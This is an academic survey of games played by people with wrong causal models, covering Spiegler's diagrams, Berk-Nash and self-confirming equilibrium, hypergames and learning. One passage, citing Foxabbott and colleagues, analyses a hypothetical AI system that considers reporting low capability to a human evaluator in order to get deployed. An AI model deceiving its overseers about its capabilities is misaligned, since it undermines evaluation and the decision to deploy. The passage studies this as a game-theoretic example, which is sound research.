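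Trembles don't correct the diagram, however. Kreps and Wilson use them to determine what a player thinks has happened before her move, whereas Spiegler uses them to give her data about an action that she normally avoids. The dieter already has plenty of data on both actions. She could find out the truth by comparing the health of people who take the supplement with that of people who don't, but her diagram implies that she only needs to look at the chemical. Her average payoff doesn't reveal the mistake either, because it matches the 0.4 she expects from each action. She gets 0.1 when she takes the supplement, which she does a quarter of the time, and 0.5 when she doesn't.

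### A plan that undermines the belief behind it

In an ordinary game, what a player expects from an action at an information set depends on her beliefs about where she is and on what happens next, not on how often she takes that action there. The dieter's expectation does depend on how often she takes the action, which causes trouble when a player makes a plan and then has to carry it out.

To see the problem in the delegation game, suppose half of all jobs contain a fault, and a check finds and repairs four faults out of five. A job fails if and only if it has an unrepaired fault, so the success rates are 0.5 without a check and 0.9 with one, as before. Let a check cost player 2 only 0.6, so that it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by at least 0.15.

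Player 2's causal diagram is check → repair → success. She is right that checks help only by leading to repairs, but she has left out faults, which affect both repairs and success. She therefore expects jobs without a repair to succeed equally often whether or not they were checked. In fact, the checked ones succeed five times out of six and the unchecked ones only half the time, because a check that finds nothing makes a fault less likely. Spiegler calls this type of diagram "retrospective choice", a term he takes from Esponda and Pouzo, and notes that it is an intuitive way to evaluate an action.

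If she checks a share q of her jobs, the jobs without a repair succeed at a rate of 0.5/(1 − 0.4q). A check leads to a repair with probability 0.4, and repaired jobs always succeed. She therefore thinks that a check raises the chance of success by

0.4 × (1 − 0.5/(1 − 0.4q)).

When she has hardly ever checked, this comes to 0.2, so she plans to check every job. When she has checked every job for a long time, it comes to about 0.07, so she stops. By then, nearly all the jobs without a repair have passed a check. These jobs do well, so she concludes that jobs do well without checks. The true effect is 0.4 throughout. If she keeps pooling old and new records, she ends up checking half her jobs, which is the only personal equilibrium.

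Player 1 gets 3 if he keeps the job and an average of 2.8 if he delegates it to someone who checks half the time, so he keeps it if he knows her habits. (Her data then come from jobs that he delegates occasionally or by mistake.) If her diagram included faults, she would check every job, and delegation would give him 3.6 and her 3. She cannot solve the problem by promising to check every job, because even if she meant it, she would come to think it was a bad idea after keeping the promise for long enough, although neither her preferences nor the jobs had changed.

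One can also describe the mistake in terms of the game tree. Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, points out that extensive-form games with hidden information have always contained something like causal interventions. When player 2 cannot tell a hard job from an easy one, she must check both with the same probability, so her decision to check is not evidence about the job's difficulty. Putting the two nodes in one information set has the same effect as removing the arrow from difficulty to check. Ortega represents causal assumptions in general as limits on what a player can know about the moves of the world.

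In the dieter's true tree, chance determines her health before she moves, and she doesn't see the result. In the tree that matches her diagram, chance determines her health last, with probabilities that depend only on the chemical. She estimates these probabilities from data. Her estimate for a normal level is 1/(1 + s), which changes whenever her strategy changes. Subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium both compare strategies while holding the probabilities of chance moves fixed.

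### Which wrong diagrams do harm

An extra arrow causes no error in Spiegler's framework, because with unlimited data the player finds that it has no effect. Missing and reversed arrows can cause errors, but they don't always make beliefs depend on behaviour. For example, Fudenberg's buyer leaves out the arrow between the object's value and the seller's bid, but her bid affects neither of them, so her belief is the same whatever she bids. The buyer who learns an object's value only when she buys it is more like player 2 with her checks, because her bids determine which objects' values she learns.

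Spiegler found a general condition, restated by Ambuehl and colleagues, under which a player's behaviour doesn't affect her beliefs about her actions. Every variable that she doesn't regard as a direct effect of her action must in fact be independent of the action, given the things she believes cause that variable. The dieter's diagram fails this test because, among people with a normal level of the chemical, everyone who doesn't take the supplement is healthy, but only half of those who take it are. Carbajal and Nachbar showed in 2025 that when the condition fails, beliefs depend on behaviour for practically every set of probabilities that fits the true diagram.

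A different condition guarantees that the player is right about how her action affects everything she cares about. She must act before observing anything. Her action and the variables that matter to her must form a group in which every pair is joined by an arrow, and the group must include every cause of its members. The group can meet these requirements either in her own diagram or in another that allows exactly the same correlations. The dieter's diagram has no arrow between the supplement and health, so she has no such guarantee. If she cared only about the chemical, she would have the guarantee with the same diagram.

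A player with a wrong diagram can still be right on average. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* (2019), Spiegler proves that a player's average forecasts are correct, whatever the true probabilities, if and only if her diagram is "perfect", meaning that any two direct causes of the same variable have an arrow between them. The dieter's diagram is perfect because no variable in it has two direct causes. She predicts health with probability 0.8 when she takes the supplement and 0.4 when she doesn't. At s = 0.25, these forecasts average to the true 0.5, even though she is wrong about the supplement's benefit.

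Someone whose diagram isn't perfect may be exploitable. In Spiegler's main example, the public believes that inflation has two unconnected causes, the central bank's policy and the level of output. In reality, output rises when inflation is higher than the public expected. For some probability distributions, the bank can then keep inflation above the public's forecasts on average and so raise output. It couldn't do this if the public believed, also wrongly, that policy affects inflation and inflation affects output. If all the variables jointly follow a normal distribution, average forecasts are correct under any diagram, so the bank can't do this under either belief.

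The errors from a wrong causal diagram can be large. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 2020 paper by Kfir Eliaz and others about researchers who study whether salt shortens life but use blood pressure as a stand-in for longevity. Even if salt and longevity are uncorrelated, combining the two correlations in the chain salt → blood pressure → longevity can give an estimated correlation as high as 0.5. With enough intermediate variables to choose from, the estimate can come arbitrarily close to 1. Spiegler's *Behavioral Causal Inference* puts upper bounds on what people lose by controlling for the wrong variables when they estimate the effect of their actions. The loss depends heavily on whether their own behaviour generates the data.

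### How people choose between causal interpretations

People do seem to understand the difference between observing an action and choosing it. In a 2009 experiment by York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman, some participants learned that an action causes a second variable, and others learned that the second variable causes the action. The two structures implied the same correlations. When participants merely saw that the action had occurred, both groups correctly drew the same conclusion about the second variable. When someone had deliberately chosen the action, the group that had learned it was a cause considered the second variable more likely to be present than the other group did, which is also correct.

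People may not stick to a wrong diagram as firmly as Spiegler's player does. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, had participants decide how much to invest by following one of two advisers. Each adviser had a causal model of how the investment, the payoff and two other variables were related, and had fitted it to data from a process the participants didn't know. One or both models could be wrong. Participants read what each model implied about the best investment, and could look at up to 18 charts of the true correlations before choosing.

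About three fifths of participants consistently rejected models that contradicted the data. Another fifth noticed a contradiction only if it showed up in a simple correlation between two variables, and missed it if they had to hold a third variable fixed. The remaining fifth didn't use the data consistently. Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90 in some cases, didn't change these results.

Most participants who couldn't or didn't rule out a model chose cautiously, by comparing the worst outcomes. When Ambuehl and Thysen restricted access to the data and to the structure of the models, two thirds chose this way and one third followed the adviser who promised more. The share who followed that adviser fell to a tenth when the researchers presented the payoffs as experiments on risk usually do.

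These results are evidence against the assumption that people never question their diagrams, at least when someone offers them an alternative and the data to test it. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) drop that assumption in their theory. Their agent assigns probabilities to several causal models and revises them after seeing the results of her choices, including results she cannot explain. But one detail of the experiment supports Spiegler. The charts included the direct relation between investment and payoff, so participants could have found the better choice without any causal model. Few looked at that relation, the same omission the dieter makes, and almost nobody relied on it alone.

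People given the same data reach different conclusions even without competing advisers. Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025), in *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, found that participants were good on average at finding regularities in a limited number of observations, but disagreed about which variables predict the outcome and how those variables are related. Some ignored relevant variables, and others used irrelevant ones. Suggested interpretations may also influence people. Chad Kendall and Constantin Charles found in 2022 that a causal story about a data set shifted people's choices in its direction. However, each story ended with advice on what to choose, and the advice alone had a similar effect.

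Sandro Ambuehl and Jindi Huang tested the dieter example in a 2025 study that Ambuehl and colleagues summarise. With these data, only the chain from action to intermediate variable to outcome can lead someone to believe the supplement works. Anyone who uses this chain must also believe that the action makes no difference once the intermediate variable is fixed. Participants' beliefs violated this requirement, and they also didn't fit the weaker theory that people combine several diagrams with different weights. Behaviour responded to changes in the environment in the directions that personal equilibrium predicts, but much less strongly than it predicts. This may be partly because people choose somewhat erratically and because many participants thought effects were only about a quarter as large as their data showed.

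So the equilibrium predicts the direction of people's mistakes better than it describes their reasoning. Choices alone may reveal more about that reasoning. In *Subjective Causality in Choice*, Ellis and Thysen prove that an analyst can work out a person's diagram from how often she chooses each action, if she behaves as the theory assumes.

Ambuehl and Huang (2026), in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, registered a further experiment with 1,080 planned participants. Each condition has 80 rounds of choices, and the analysis plan uses the last 30, when participants have had time to learn and have less reason to experiment. In some conditions, the action has no effect on the outcome. In matching conditions, the chain is the true structure, and its probabilities are set to reproduce either the frequencies or the fitted probabilities from the no-effect conditions. If people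 only fit the chain to what they see, they should behave the same way in both.

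## Why subgame perfection does not carry over

Subgame perfection rules out (Keep, Skip) in the delegation game because player 1 can work out that player 2 would check if he delegated. This reasoning rests on five premises, which are easy to overlook when both players know the game:

1. All players recognise the same subgames.
2. Each player can predict what a rational opponent would do in a subgame.
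3. Something determines what players believe about the parts of the tree that play doesn't reach.
4. What a player plans to do at a later move is what she will choose when she gets there.
5. Choosing a complete plan in advance comes to the same thing as choosing move by move.

When a player has the wrong model of the game, the kind of error determines which properties of subgame perfection fail. A false belief about a single probability is enough to make at least one of them fail.

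### One tree, three predictions

Suppose player 2 wrongly believes that checking has no effect on a job's chance of success, which she puts at 0.5. She expects a payoff of 2 from skipping and 1 from checking, so she skips. She would check only if she believed that checking raised the chance of success by more than 0.25.

Player 1 knows the true success rates. What he does depends on what he thinks she believes:

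| Beliefs | Player 1 | Player 2, if he delegates | He expects | He gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is wrong, and he knows it | Keeps | Skips | 3 | 3 |
| She is wrong, but he assumes she knows the truth | Delegates | Skips | 3.6 | 2 |
| She knows the truth, and he knows that she does | Delegates | Checks | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Backward induction produces all three predictions. In each row, player 1 works out what player 2 would do with the job, replaces her subgame with the resulting payoff, and compares that payoff with 3. The tree and the true probabilities are the same in every row. In the first two rows, each player's beliefs about the success rates are also the same, and only player 1's belief about player 2's belief differs. So to predict play, we need to know more than the true game and each player's model of it.

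Player 2's experience gives her no reason to change her mind. If player 1 delegates and she skips, half her jobs succeed, as her model predicts. Even if she were unsure of the success rate and certain only that it doesn't depend on checking, no record of successes and failures could persuade her to check. In their 2026 survey, Esponda and Pouzo call outcomes "subjectively exogenous" for someone with a model like this. If she had checked every job so far, she would have seen 90% of them succeed and concluded that the jobs were easy. She would then expect 3.6 from skipping and 2.6 from checking, so she would skip the next one.

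Player 1 may be surprised by the results. If he delegates because he thinks she knows the truth, he expects nine in ten jobs to succeed, but only half do.

### Recognising the same subgames

In the table, both players have the same tree in mind, so they agree about where its subgame starts. But a player who is wrong about who can observe what has the wrong information sets in mind. Since a subgame cannot contain only part of an information set, that player can also be wrong about which subgames exist.

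Suppose that, in the version of the game with an easy job and a hard one, player 2 can see which job she has received but player 1 believes she can't. In the true tree, each job starts its own subgame, so subgame perfection requires her to check the hard job but not the easy one. If player 1 knew this, he would delegate the hard job and get 3.6. But the tree he has in mind has no proper subgames, so subgame perfection puts almost no restriction on what he expects her to do. He can expect her to skip every check and therefore keep the job.

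If one player has never thought of some move, the two players' game trees may not contain the same nodes. A theory can exclude such differences by assumption. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2021) lets players disagree about which payoffs are possible but keeps the rules of the game common knowledge, so everyone knows who moves when, with which actions and what information, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

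### Predicting a rational opponent

The standard solutions make strong assumptions about what players know about each other's rationality. According to *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016), sequential equilibrium requires common knowledge that every player is always rational, or at least makes choices at most infinitesimally worse than the best one.

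In the delegation game, player 2 is rational in every row of the table, and player 1 never doubts it. When he delegates and loses money, he has misjudged which action is rational for her, because he works it out from the true success rates while she uses the rates in her own model. Knowing that an opponent is rational therefore does little to help a player predict her action unless he also knows her model.

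The result can be behaviour that is not an equilibrium of any game that either player has in mind. (Delegate, Skip) is not a Nash equilibrium of the true game or of the game as player 2 sees it, because in both games player 1 would rather keep the job if player 2 skips. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives a more elaborate example, in which a human evaluates an AI system. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports its capability as high or low, and the human, who can see the true capability, decides whether to deploy it. The human gains 1 from deploying an honest system and loses 5 from deploying a dishonest one. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not, so it should tell the truth.

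But the system believes that the human sees only its report and is worried about dangerous capabilities. In that game, the human gains 1 from deploying a weak system and loses 5 from deploying a strong one. The system can always report low capability, and the human will still deploy it, because the expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 is better than the 0 from not deploying. In reality, a highly capable system that does this gets caught and the human doesn't deploy it, so the system would do better to be honest.

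Small errors may be harmless. If player 2 thought that a check raised the chance of success by 0.3, she would still check, and player 1 would predict her choice correctly. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove something similar for a solution based on backward induction. If the solution rules out a strategy when players agree about the possible payoffs, it also rules out that strategy when they disagree slightly. This result doesn't cover player 2's actual error, which puts her estimate below the 0.25 needed to make checking worthwhile.

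Their result also depends on how players interpret surprises. Under backward induction, a player can treat an unexpected move as a mistake, whereas under forward induction the player treats it as a deliberate choice that reveals what the mover knows or intends. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that the predictions of forward induction can fail when players have arbitrarily small disagreements. One player may have a good reason for a move that the other cannot explain as rational, and the other may then form any expectation about later play.

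A battle of 1597 illustrates the problem. The Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin met a Japanese fleet of over 120 warships with 13 of his own, in a narrow strait he had chosen, where the current reverses every three hours. The Japanese commanders knew how skilled he was, so they might have wondered why he was willing to fight at such odds. But they had not conceived of such a tide, and his decision to fight did not make them think of it. They attacked, the current turned, and they lost 30 ships.

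### Beliefs about what never happens

Players who know the game can predict what would happen in a subgame by solving it, without data about it. Players with uncertain or wrong models have to rely partly on experience, and they can't observe what would follow a move that nobody makes.

Suppose player 2's model is correctly specified. She thinks checks may have no effect or may raise the chance of success by 0.4. As long as player 1 keeps every job, she receives none, so both possibilities fit her data perfectly. She may then be convinced that checks are useless and plan to skip them. If player 1 expects this, he keeps the job, so (Keep, Skip) is again an equilibrium. In the original equilibrium, she would have abandoned her plan to skip if a job had arrived. Now she would carry it out, because it is the best plan given her belief. Requiring her to choose optimally in the subgame no longer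 removes the equilibrium, because nothing restricts that belief.

Trembles help if player 2 is merely uncertain whether checking matters. If player 1 occasionally delegates by mistake and she occasionally checks by mistake, she will eventually check enough jobs to learn that 90% of checked jobs succeed. But suppose she is certain that checking makes no difference and is unsure only of the overall success rate. If she checks 1% of her jobs by accident, her best-fitting estimate of that rate is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.504, and she keeps skipping the check. Trembles then determine her belief, but that belief is wrong. They also don't determine what she should believe after a move that is impossible under her model.

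### Plans and later choices

However wrong a player's model is, she will still want to carry out the plan she judged best at the start, provided she keeps the same model throughout, updates by Bayes' rule and never observes anything to which her model gives probability zero.

For example, suppose player 2 thinks a check is equally likely to raise the chance of success by 0.4 or to do nothing. Before she decides whether to check, she may hear a favourable report about checks, which she considers twice as likely if they work. After such a report, she believes with probability 2/3 that they work, expects a rise of about 0.27, and checks. She plans this in advance and follows the plan even if the reports are actually worthless, with favourable ones just as common when checks do nothing as when they work.

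Player 2's plan can fail when she is wrong about how she will react to the report. Bohren and Hauser, in *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, show that a misspecified model can be split into a rule for updating beliefs and a forecast of one's own future beliefs, and they work out when a given rule and forecast can belong to the same model. Suppose player 2 expects to ignore the report. She then forecasts that she will expect a rise of 0.2 whatever she hears, so she plans to skip. But when a favourable report arrives, it persuades her and she checks. If player 1 based his prediction on her plan, he kept a job that she would have checked. In the previous section, her plan failed instead because carrying it out changed the data she used to estimate the value of checking.

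A player can randomise by drawing a whole plan before play starts (a mixed strategy) or by drawing an action at each information set as she reaches it (a behaviour strategy). Suppose she tosses a coin between "A now and C later" and "B now and D later". She can achieve the same thing move by move if she chooses A or B with equal probability and then follows A with C and B with D, but she has to remember her first choice. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy if and only if the player has perfect recall.

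Kuhn's theorem doesn't depend on the probabilities of chance events, so it still holds when player 2 has a false belief about checking. It can fail, however, when players are unaware of parts of the game. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, prove that perfect recall still guarantees an equivalent behaviour strategy, but only with an extra condition that excludes players who are unaware of what happened and believe that something else did. Player 2 violates this condition if she has never thought of easy jobs, receives one and takes it for a hard one. The converse, that equivalence implies perfect recall, holds in their setting only if nobody's awareness changes during play.

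The idea of a complete plan also loses some of its meaning. A player who doesn't know all her possible actions can randomise only over the incomplete plans she can think of, and she has to choose again when she discovers more actions. In Foo and Schipper's framework, each player always expects to keep her present view of the game, even if the next move will change it.

### How far Berk-Nash equilibrium reaches

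In their 2016 article, Esponda and Pouzo discussed extensive-form games in one paragraph. They wrote that their results apply if players know the extensive form and choose plans that specify an action for every situation. They considered the right approach "less clear" in other cases. A player with a wrong view of the tree may not know which strategies she has, and if players actually move one after another, the theory has to define and update a belief at every information set. They left this for future work.

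One can apply Berk-Nash equilibrium to the delegation game on those terms, since player 2 is wrong only about a probability. She commits to a plan, player 1 chooses whether to delegate, and both learn from the results. But if he keeps the job, any plan is optimal for her, because her plan never affects the outcome. Berk-Nash equilibrium then has the same weakness as Nash equilibrium, and it restricts her beliefs less.

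The article also cites two earlier approaches to sequential play. In Philippe Jehiel's 1995 work, players take turns and look only a limited number of periods ahead. In a 2007 paper by Jehiel and Dov Samet, players simplify the game tree by grouping similar nodes. Both approaches require players' beliefs to be correct within their simplified view, so they cover particular simplifications, not wrong models in general.

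Later work has studied learning in more depth but has not extended to extensive-form games. In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) look for the largest set of actions that justify one another, in the sense that each is optimal under some belief that best fits the outcomes of play within the set. They consider only complete-information games, where nobody has private information. The games section of their January 2026 survey is also limited to these games. Its players move simultaneously and may be wrong about the consequences of a combination of actions, but they know how often the others take each action. The survey mentions but does not cover research on people who learn from their predecessors' choices, on single decision makers in changing environments, and on when to stop searching. It contains no solution concept for extensive-form games.

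The assumption that players know how the others behave is harder to defend in a game tree. Esponda and Pouzo justify it by supposing that everyone's actions are public in every period, so players can count them. If play never reaches a node, there are no actions to count, so players can't learn this way what others plan to do there.

They also explain why they don't model players who try to influence what others learn. The theory would then have to specify what each player believes about the others' models, what she believes they believe about hers, and so on without end. Nash and Berk-Nash equilibrium avoid this regress because players respond only to observed behaviour. The delegation game requires the first step of the regress before anyone has learned anything, because player 1's choice depends on what he thinks player 2 believes about checks.

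### Whose subgames?

A natural repair is to keep requiring that everyone choose optimally in every subgame, but to specify whose version of the game is meant. There are three obvious candidates.

If players must choose optimally in every subgame of the objective game (the true one), the only solution is (Delegate, Check), whatever anyone believes. This solution is wrong whenever player 2 is mistaken, because it requires her to act on a fact she doesn't believe. It is useful only as a benchmark for measuring the effect of her error, which lowers player 1's payoff by 0.6 if he knows about it and by 1.6 if he doesn't.

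**Perceived games.** Hypergame theory, which Peter Bennett developed in the 1970s to analyse conflicts, gives each player her own perceived game. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) reports the usual definition of an equilibrium as a list of actions that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceived game. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) calls this the strong version. In the weak version, each player's action need only belong to some Nash equilibrium of her own perceived game.

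These definitions are for one-shot games, but we can apply them to the delegation game by replacing "Nash" with "subgame perfect". Player 1's game is the true game, and its only subgame perfect equilibrium is (Delegate, Check). The only one in player 2's game is (Keep, Skip). No pair of strategies is an equilibrium of both games, so the strong version has no solution. The weak version combines his Delegate with her Skip. This combination is correct if he assumes she knows the true game, but wrong if he knows about her error, because he solves his own game as if she shared his model.

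The weak version is also too permissive when there are several equilibria. Suppose two people want to meet at either the station or the café, and both understand the situation perfectly. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. Their choices therefore satisfy the weak version even if one goes to the station and the other to the café, because each choice is part of some equilibrium.

Both versions also take the perceived games as given. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (2024) makes the related criticism that the actual game has no influence on the outcome of a hypergame. Player 1 could delegate for years, expecting 3.6 and getting 2, and his behaviour would still count as an equilibrium.

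**The game one attributes to others.** Here, each player predicts an opponent's play by solving the game he thinks she is playing, then chooses what is best under his own model. This gives the right prediction in all three rows of the table. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) treats one-shot conflicts in much the same way. If neither side knows about a misperception, each plays the equilibrium strategy of its own game. If one side knows, it takes the other's mistaken game into account, while the other still plays the equilibrium strategy of its own game.

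This candidate works well in the delegation game partly because the game is short. Player 2 moves last and doesn't need to predict anyone. If player 1 had another move after hers, her choice would depend on the game she attributes to him, and his first move would depend on what he thinks she attributes to him. Each further move can require another layer of beliefs, and the definition doesn't restrict those beliefs, so an analyst can choose them to explain either of player 1's choices.

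The requirements placed on the imagined opponent's behavior also matter. When player 1 wrongly assumes that player 2 knows the truth, a full description of the situation has to include both the real player 2, who thinks checks are useless, and the one he imagines, who knows they work. Foxabbott and colleagues point out that a Nash equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be optimal only under the beliefs that player really has. The imagined player 2 may therefore do anything, including skip. If player 1 expects her to skip, he keeps the job, and the result counts as an equilibrium although he has no reason to expect this from someone who knows that checks work. Nash equilibrium similarly allows irrational plans at unreached nodes in ordinary games, but here the unreached part is a situation that exists only in player 1's mind.

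One solution is to limit the layers of beliefs to a finite number and solve from the innermost layer outwards, so that every imagined player responds optimally to the beliefs she is imagined to have. In the delegation game, the imagined player 2 then checks, player 1 delegates, and the real player 2 skips. The procedure predicts what the players do the first time they play, but it doesn't determine what player 1 should conclude when half his jobs fail.

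## What repeated play corrects and what it leaves wrong

If player 1 wrongly assumes that player 2 knows what a check is worth, he delegates, and half his jobs fail. Over many plays, he notices that she skips the checks, and he goes back to keeping the job. Repetition corrects his error because delegating keeps producing evidence against it. Other errors survive any amount of repetition, either because play never produces the evidence that would expose them or because the player's model leads her to misread that evidence.

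### Self-confirming equilibrium

Self-confirming equilibrium describes where learning can stop when evidence is missing. Pierpaolo Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium", and Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-confirming equilibrium*, developed it independently. A list of strategies is a self-confirming equilibrium if each player has a belief about the others' strategies that meets two conditions:

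1. Her own strategy is a best response to the belief.
2. The belief is right about what the others do at every information set that play reaches with positive probability.

In the delegation game, (Keep, Check) is self-confirming if player 1 expects player 2 to skip. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would gain by delegating. But an observer sees only player 1 keeping the job, which also happens in the Nash equilibrium (Keep, Skip).

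Other self-confirming equilibria can have outcomes that no Nash equilibrium produces, because people in the same role can hold different beliefs. Suppose many people play as player 1, and each sees only the results of his own games. Half of them expect player 2 to skip, so they keep their jobs. The others delegate and see that she checks. Nobody observes anything that contradicts his belief, so this mixture can last. In a Nash equilibrium, if anyone delegates, player 2 checks, and everyone in player 1's role then prefers to delegate. A self-confirming equilibrium with one belief per role rules out the mixture for the same reason. Fudenberg and Levine call the version that allows several beliefs per role "heterogeneous".

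Whether such differences last depends on what each player experiences. *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (Fudenberg and Vespa, 2019) uses a laboratory game in which chance makes a player Red or Blue, and she chooses In or Out. Red players should choose In. If chance assigns a new colour every round, everyone is sometimes Red, sees how others respond to In, and learns that In is also best for Blue. The only self-confirming equilibrium is then the Nash equilibrium. If colours stay fixed, a Blue player who always chooses Out may never learn that In is better for her.

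With three players, mistaken beliefs can survive repeated play even if everyone in the same role holds the same belief. Suppose two partners share a machine, and sharing is worth 1 to each. Player 1 can call in an arbitrator, and if he doesn't, player 2 can. The arbitrator gives the whole machine to one partner, who values it at 3, and the other gets nothing. Her fee doesn't depend on her decision, and she can't tell who called her. If each partner expects her to favour the other, neither calls her, so they go on sharing and never see whom she would choose.

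In a Nash equilibrium, both partners would be right about the arbitrator. Let r be the probability that she favours player 1. He is willing to share if 3r ≤ 1, so r can be at most 1/3. Player 2 is willing to share if 3(1 − r) ≤ 1, so r must be at least 2/3. No value of r satisfies both, so they can't share for certain in any Nash equilibrium. (If the arbitrator could tell who had called, she could plan to rule against the caller, and sharing would be a Nash equilibrium.)

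Consistent self-confirming equilibrium also requires each player to be right about what happens at information sets that play could reach if the others deviated while she kept to her own strategy. The rationale is that others occasionally deviate and she sees what follows. In the example, each partner would occasionally see the other call the arbitrator, so both would learn r and at least one would stop sharing. Fudenberg and Levine claimed that consistency and some other conditions on beliefs guarantee the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample and proved a corrected theorem with a stronger form of consistency.

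Players may also be able to rule out some beliefs without data. In *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) assume that players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to predict behaviour off the path. If player 1 knows that player 2 gets an average of 2.6 from checking and 2 from skipping, he can't expect her to skip, so he delegates. This works only if she believes the correct success rates.

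### Experiments and patience

Players can also produce the missing data themselves by experimenting. Fudenberg and Kreps (1995), in *Learning in extensive-form games I. Self-confirming equilibria*, model players who play the same game repeatedly, predict others from the record of past play, and eventually choose what seems best for the current round. They see only the path of play, so they may never learn what others would do in parts of the tree that play doesn't keep reaching. To reach a Nash equilibrium, players have to keep trying their alternatives until they know what would follow. Subgame perfection requires more, because players also have to learn what is best at nodes that play reaches only after several deviations.

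Such learning can be extremely slow. Suppose player 2 is unsure whether checks work and normally skips them, so player 1 normally keeps the job. Their experiments must become rare for play to settle, but they must never stop. If player 1 delegates in round t with probability 1/t, he delegates about 14 times in the first million rounds. If player 2 checks her n-th job with probability 1/n, she checks about three of those 14. She will eventually learn what checks do, but only after an enormous number of rounds. If she instead checked a job delegated in round t with probability 1/t, she would make fewer than two checks on average even if play went on forever.

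It is also unclear why a rational player would make these experiments. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that player 2 always checks, and otherwise expects her always to skip. Trying delegation once would tell him which is true. If she checks, he gains 0.6 in this and every later round. If she skips, he loses 1 once. Let δ be his discount factor, meaning that a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. He should experiment if

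0.1 × 0.6/(1 − δ) > 0.9 × 1,

that is, if 1/(1 − δ) exceeds 15. With δ = 0.99 it is 100, so he delegates once to find out.

Player 2 faces the same calculation if she thinks there is a 10% chance that checks work and one check would settle the matter. She would gain 0.6 per job if they work and lose 1 once if they don't. But if a job reaches her only once in 100 rounds, her next job counts only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, times as much as the present one. All her jobs together then count as much as 1/(1 − 0.37), or about 1.6, present jobs, instead of 100. This is far below the 15 needed to justify a check, so she skips. Anyone who tries delegating to her sees her skip and goes back to keeping the job. (Keep, Skip) therefore survives, although both players are patient and neither has ruled out the truth.

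She would experiment if she were patient enough and the rate of jobs stayed fixed at one in 100 rounds. But the rate isn't fixed, because people in player 1's role stop delegating once they have seen her skip. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique*, report that patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about play one step off the path, but that false beliefs about play two or more steps off it can persist even as the discount factor approaches 1.

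### More data, same mistake

All of this assumes that players would recognise the truth if they saw enough data, which a player with a misspecified model may not do. Esponda and Pouzo discuss a worker who overrates her ability, a case that Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack studied in 2018. Her average output is (ability + effort) × return. She is certain of her estimate of her ability and learns the return from her output.

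For example, let her true ability be 1, the ability she believes she has 2, and the true return 1. Effort costs her half its square, so her best effort equals the return, and 1 would be ideal. Suppose she starts with the right return, works at each level long enough to average out the noise, and then refits her model to the latest results:

| Effort | Output she expects | Average output | Return she infers | Average payoff |
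|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 1.5 |
| 0.667 | 1.778 | 1.667 | 0.625 | 1.444 |
| 0.625 | 1.641 | 1.625 | 0.619 | 1.430 |
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 1.427 |

She starts with the ideal level of effort, and each thing she learns makes her worse off. Because she can't attribute the disappointing output to her ability, she concludes that effort produces little and reduces it. The last row shows a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which her average output equals what she expects.

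Experimenting doesn't correct her mistake. If she spends half her time at effort 0 and half at effort 1, her average outputs are 1 and 2, which shows that a unit of effort adds 1. But with her belief about her ability fixed at 2, the best-fitting return is 8/13, or about 0.615. That estimate predicts outputs of 1.23 and 1.85, which are wrong at both effort levels, and it again leads her to work too little. To draw the right conclusion, she would have to question her belief about her ability.

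A player with the wrong model may also never stop experimenting. Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack showed in 2017 that a forward-looking player can keep seeing a benefit in further experiments, so her actions never settle even where a short-sighted player's would.

### Where misspecified learning can settle

If a player's action settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Once she has repeated an action long enough, nearly all her data come from it, and her belief concentrates on the descriptions that fit those data best. If the action weren't optimal under any such belief, she would eventually switch.

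Her belief may keep moving, though, like that of the observer who thinks a fair coin's chance of heads must be either 0.25 or 0.75. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the odds are around 3¹⁰⁰ to 1, or 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1, in favour of one of the two wrong values. The difference changes sign infinitely often, and each time it does, the observer switches to favouring the other value.

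Such swings can undermine an equilibrium. Suppose player 2 skips every check, so half of all delegated jobs succeed, and player 1 considers only success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 possible. Both rates fit the results equally badly, so there is a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which he believes the rate is 0.9, which makes delegating worth 3.6 to him, and always delegates. But sooner or later enough failures will convince him that the rate is 0.1, and he will keep the job and see no more results that could change his mind.

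Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) prove in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* that, however patient a player is, her action can settle only on a uniform Berk-Nash equilibrium. Such an action must be optimal whichever of the best-fitting predictions about its results she believes. Delegating fails this test because it is a bad choice if the success rate is 0.1. Keeping the job passes because both descriptions give the same outcome when player 1 keeps it.

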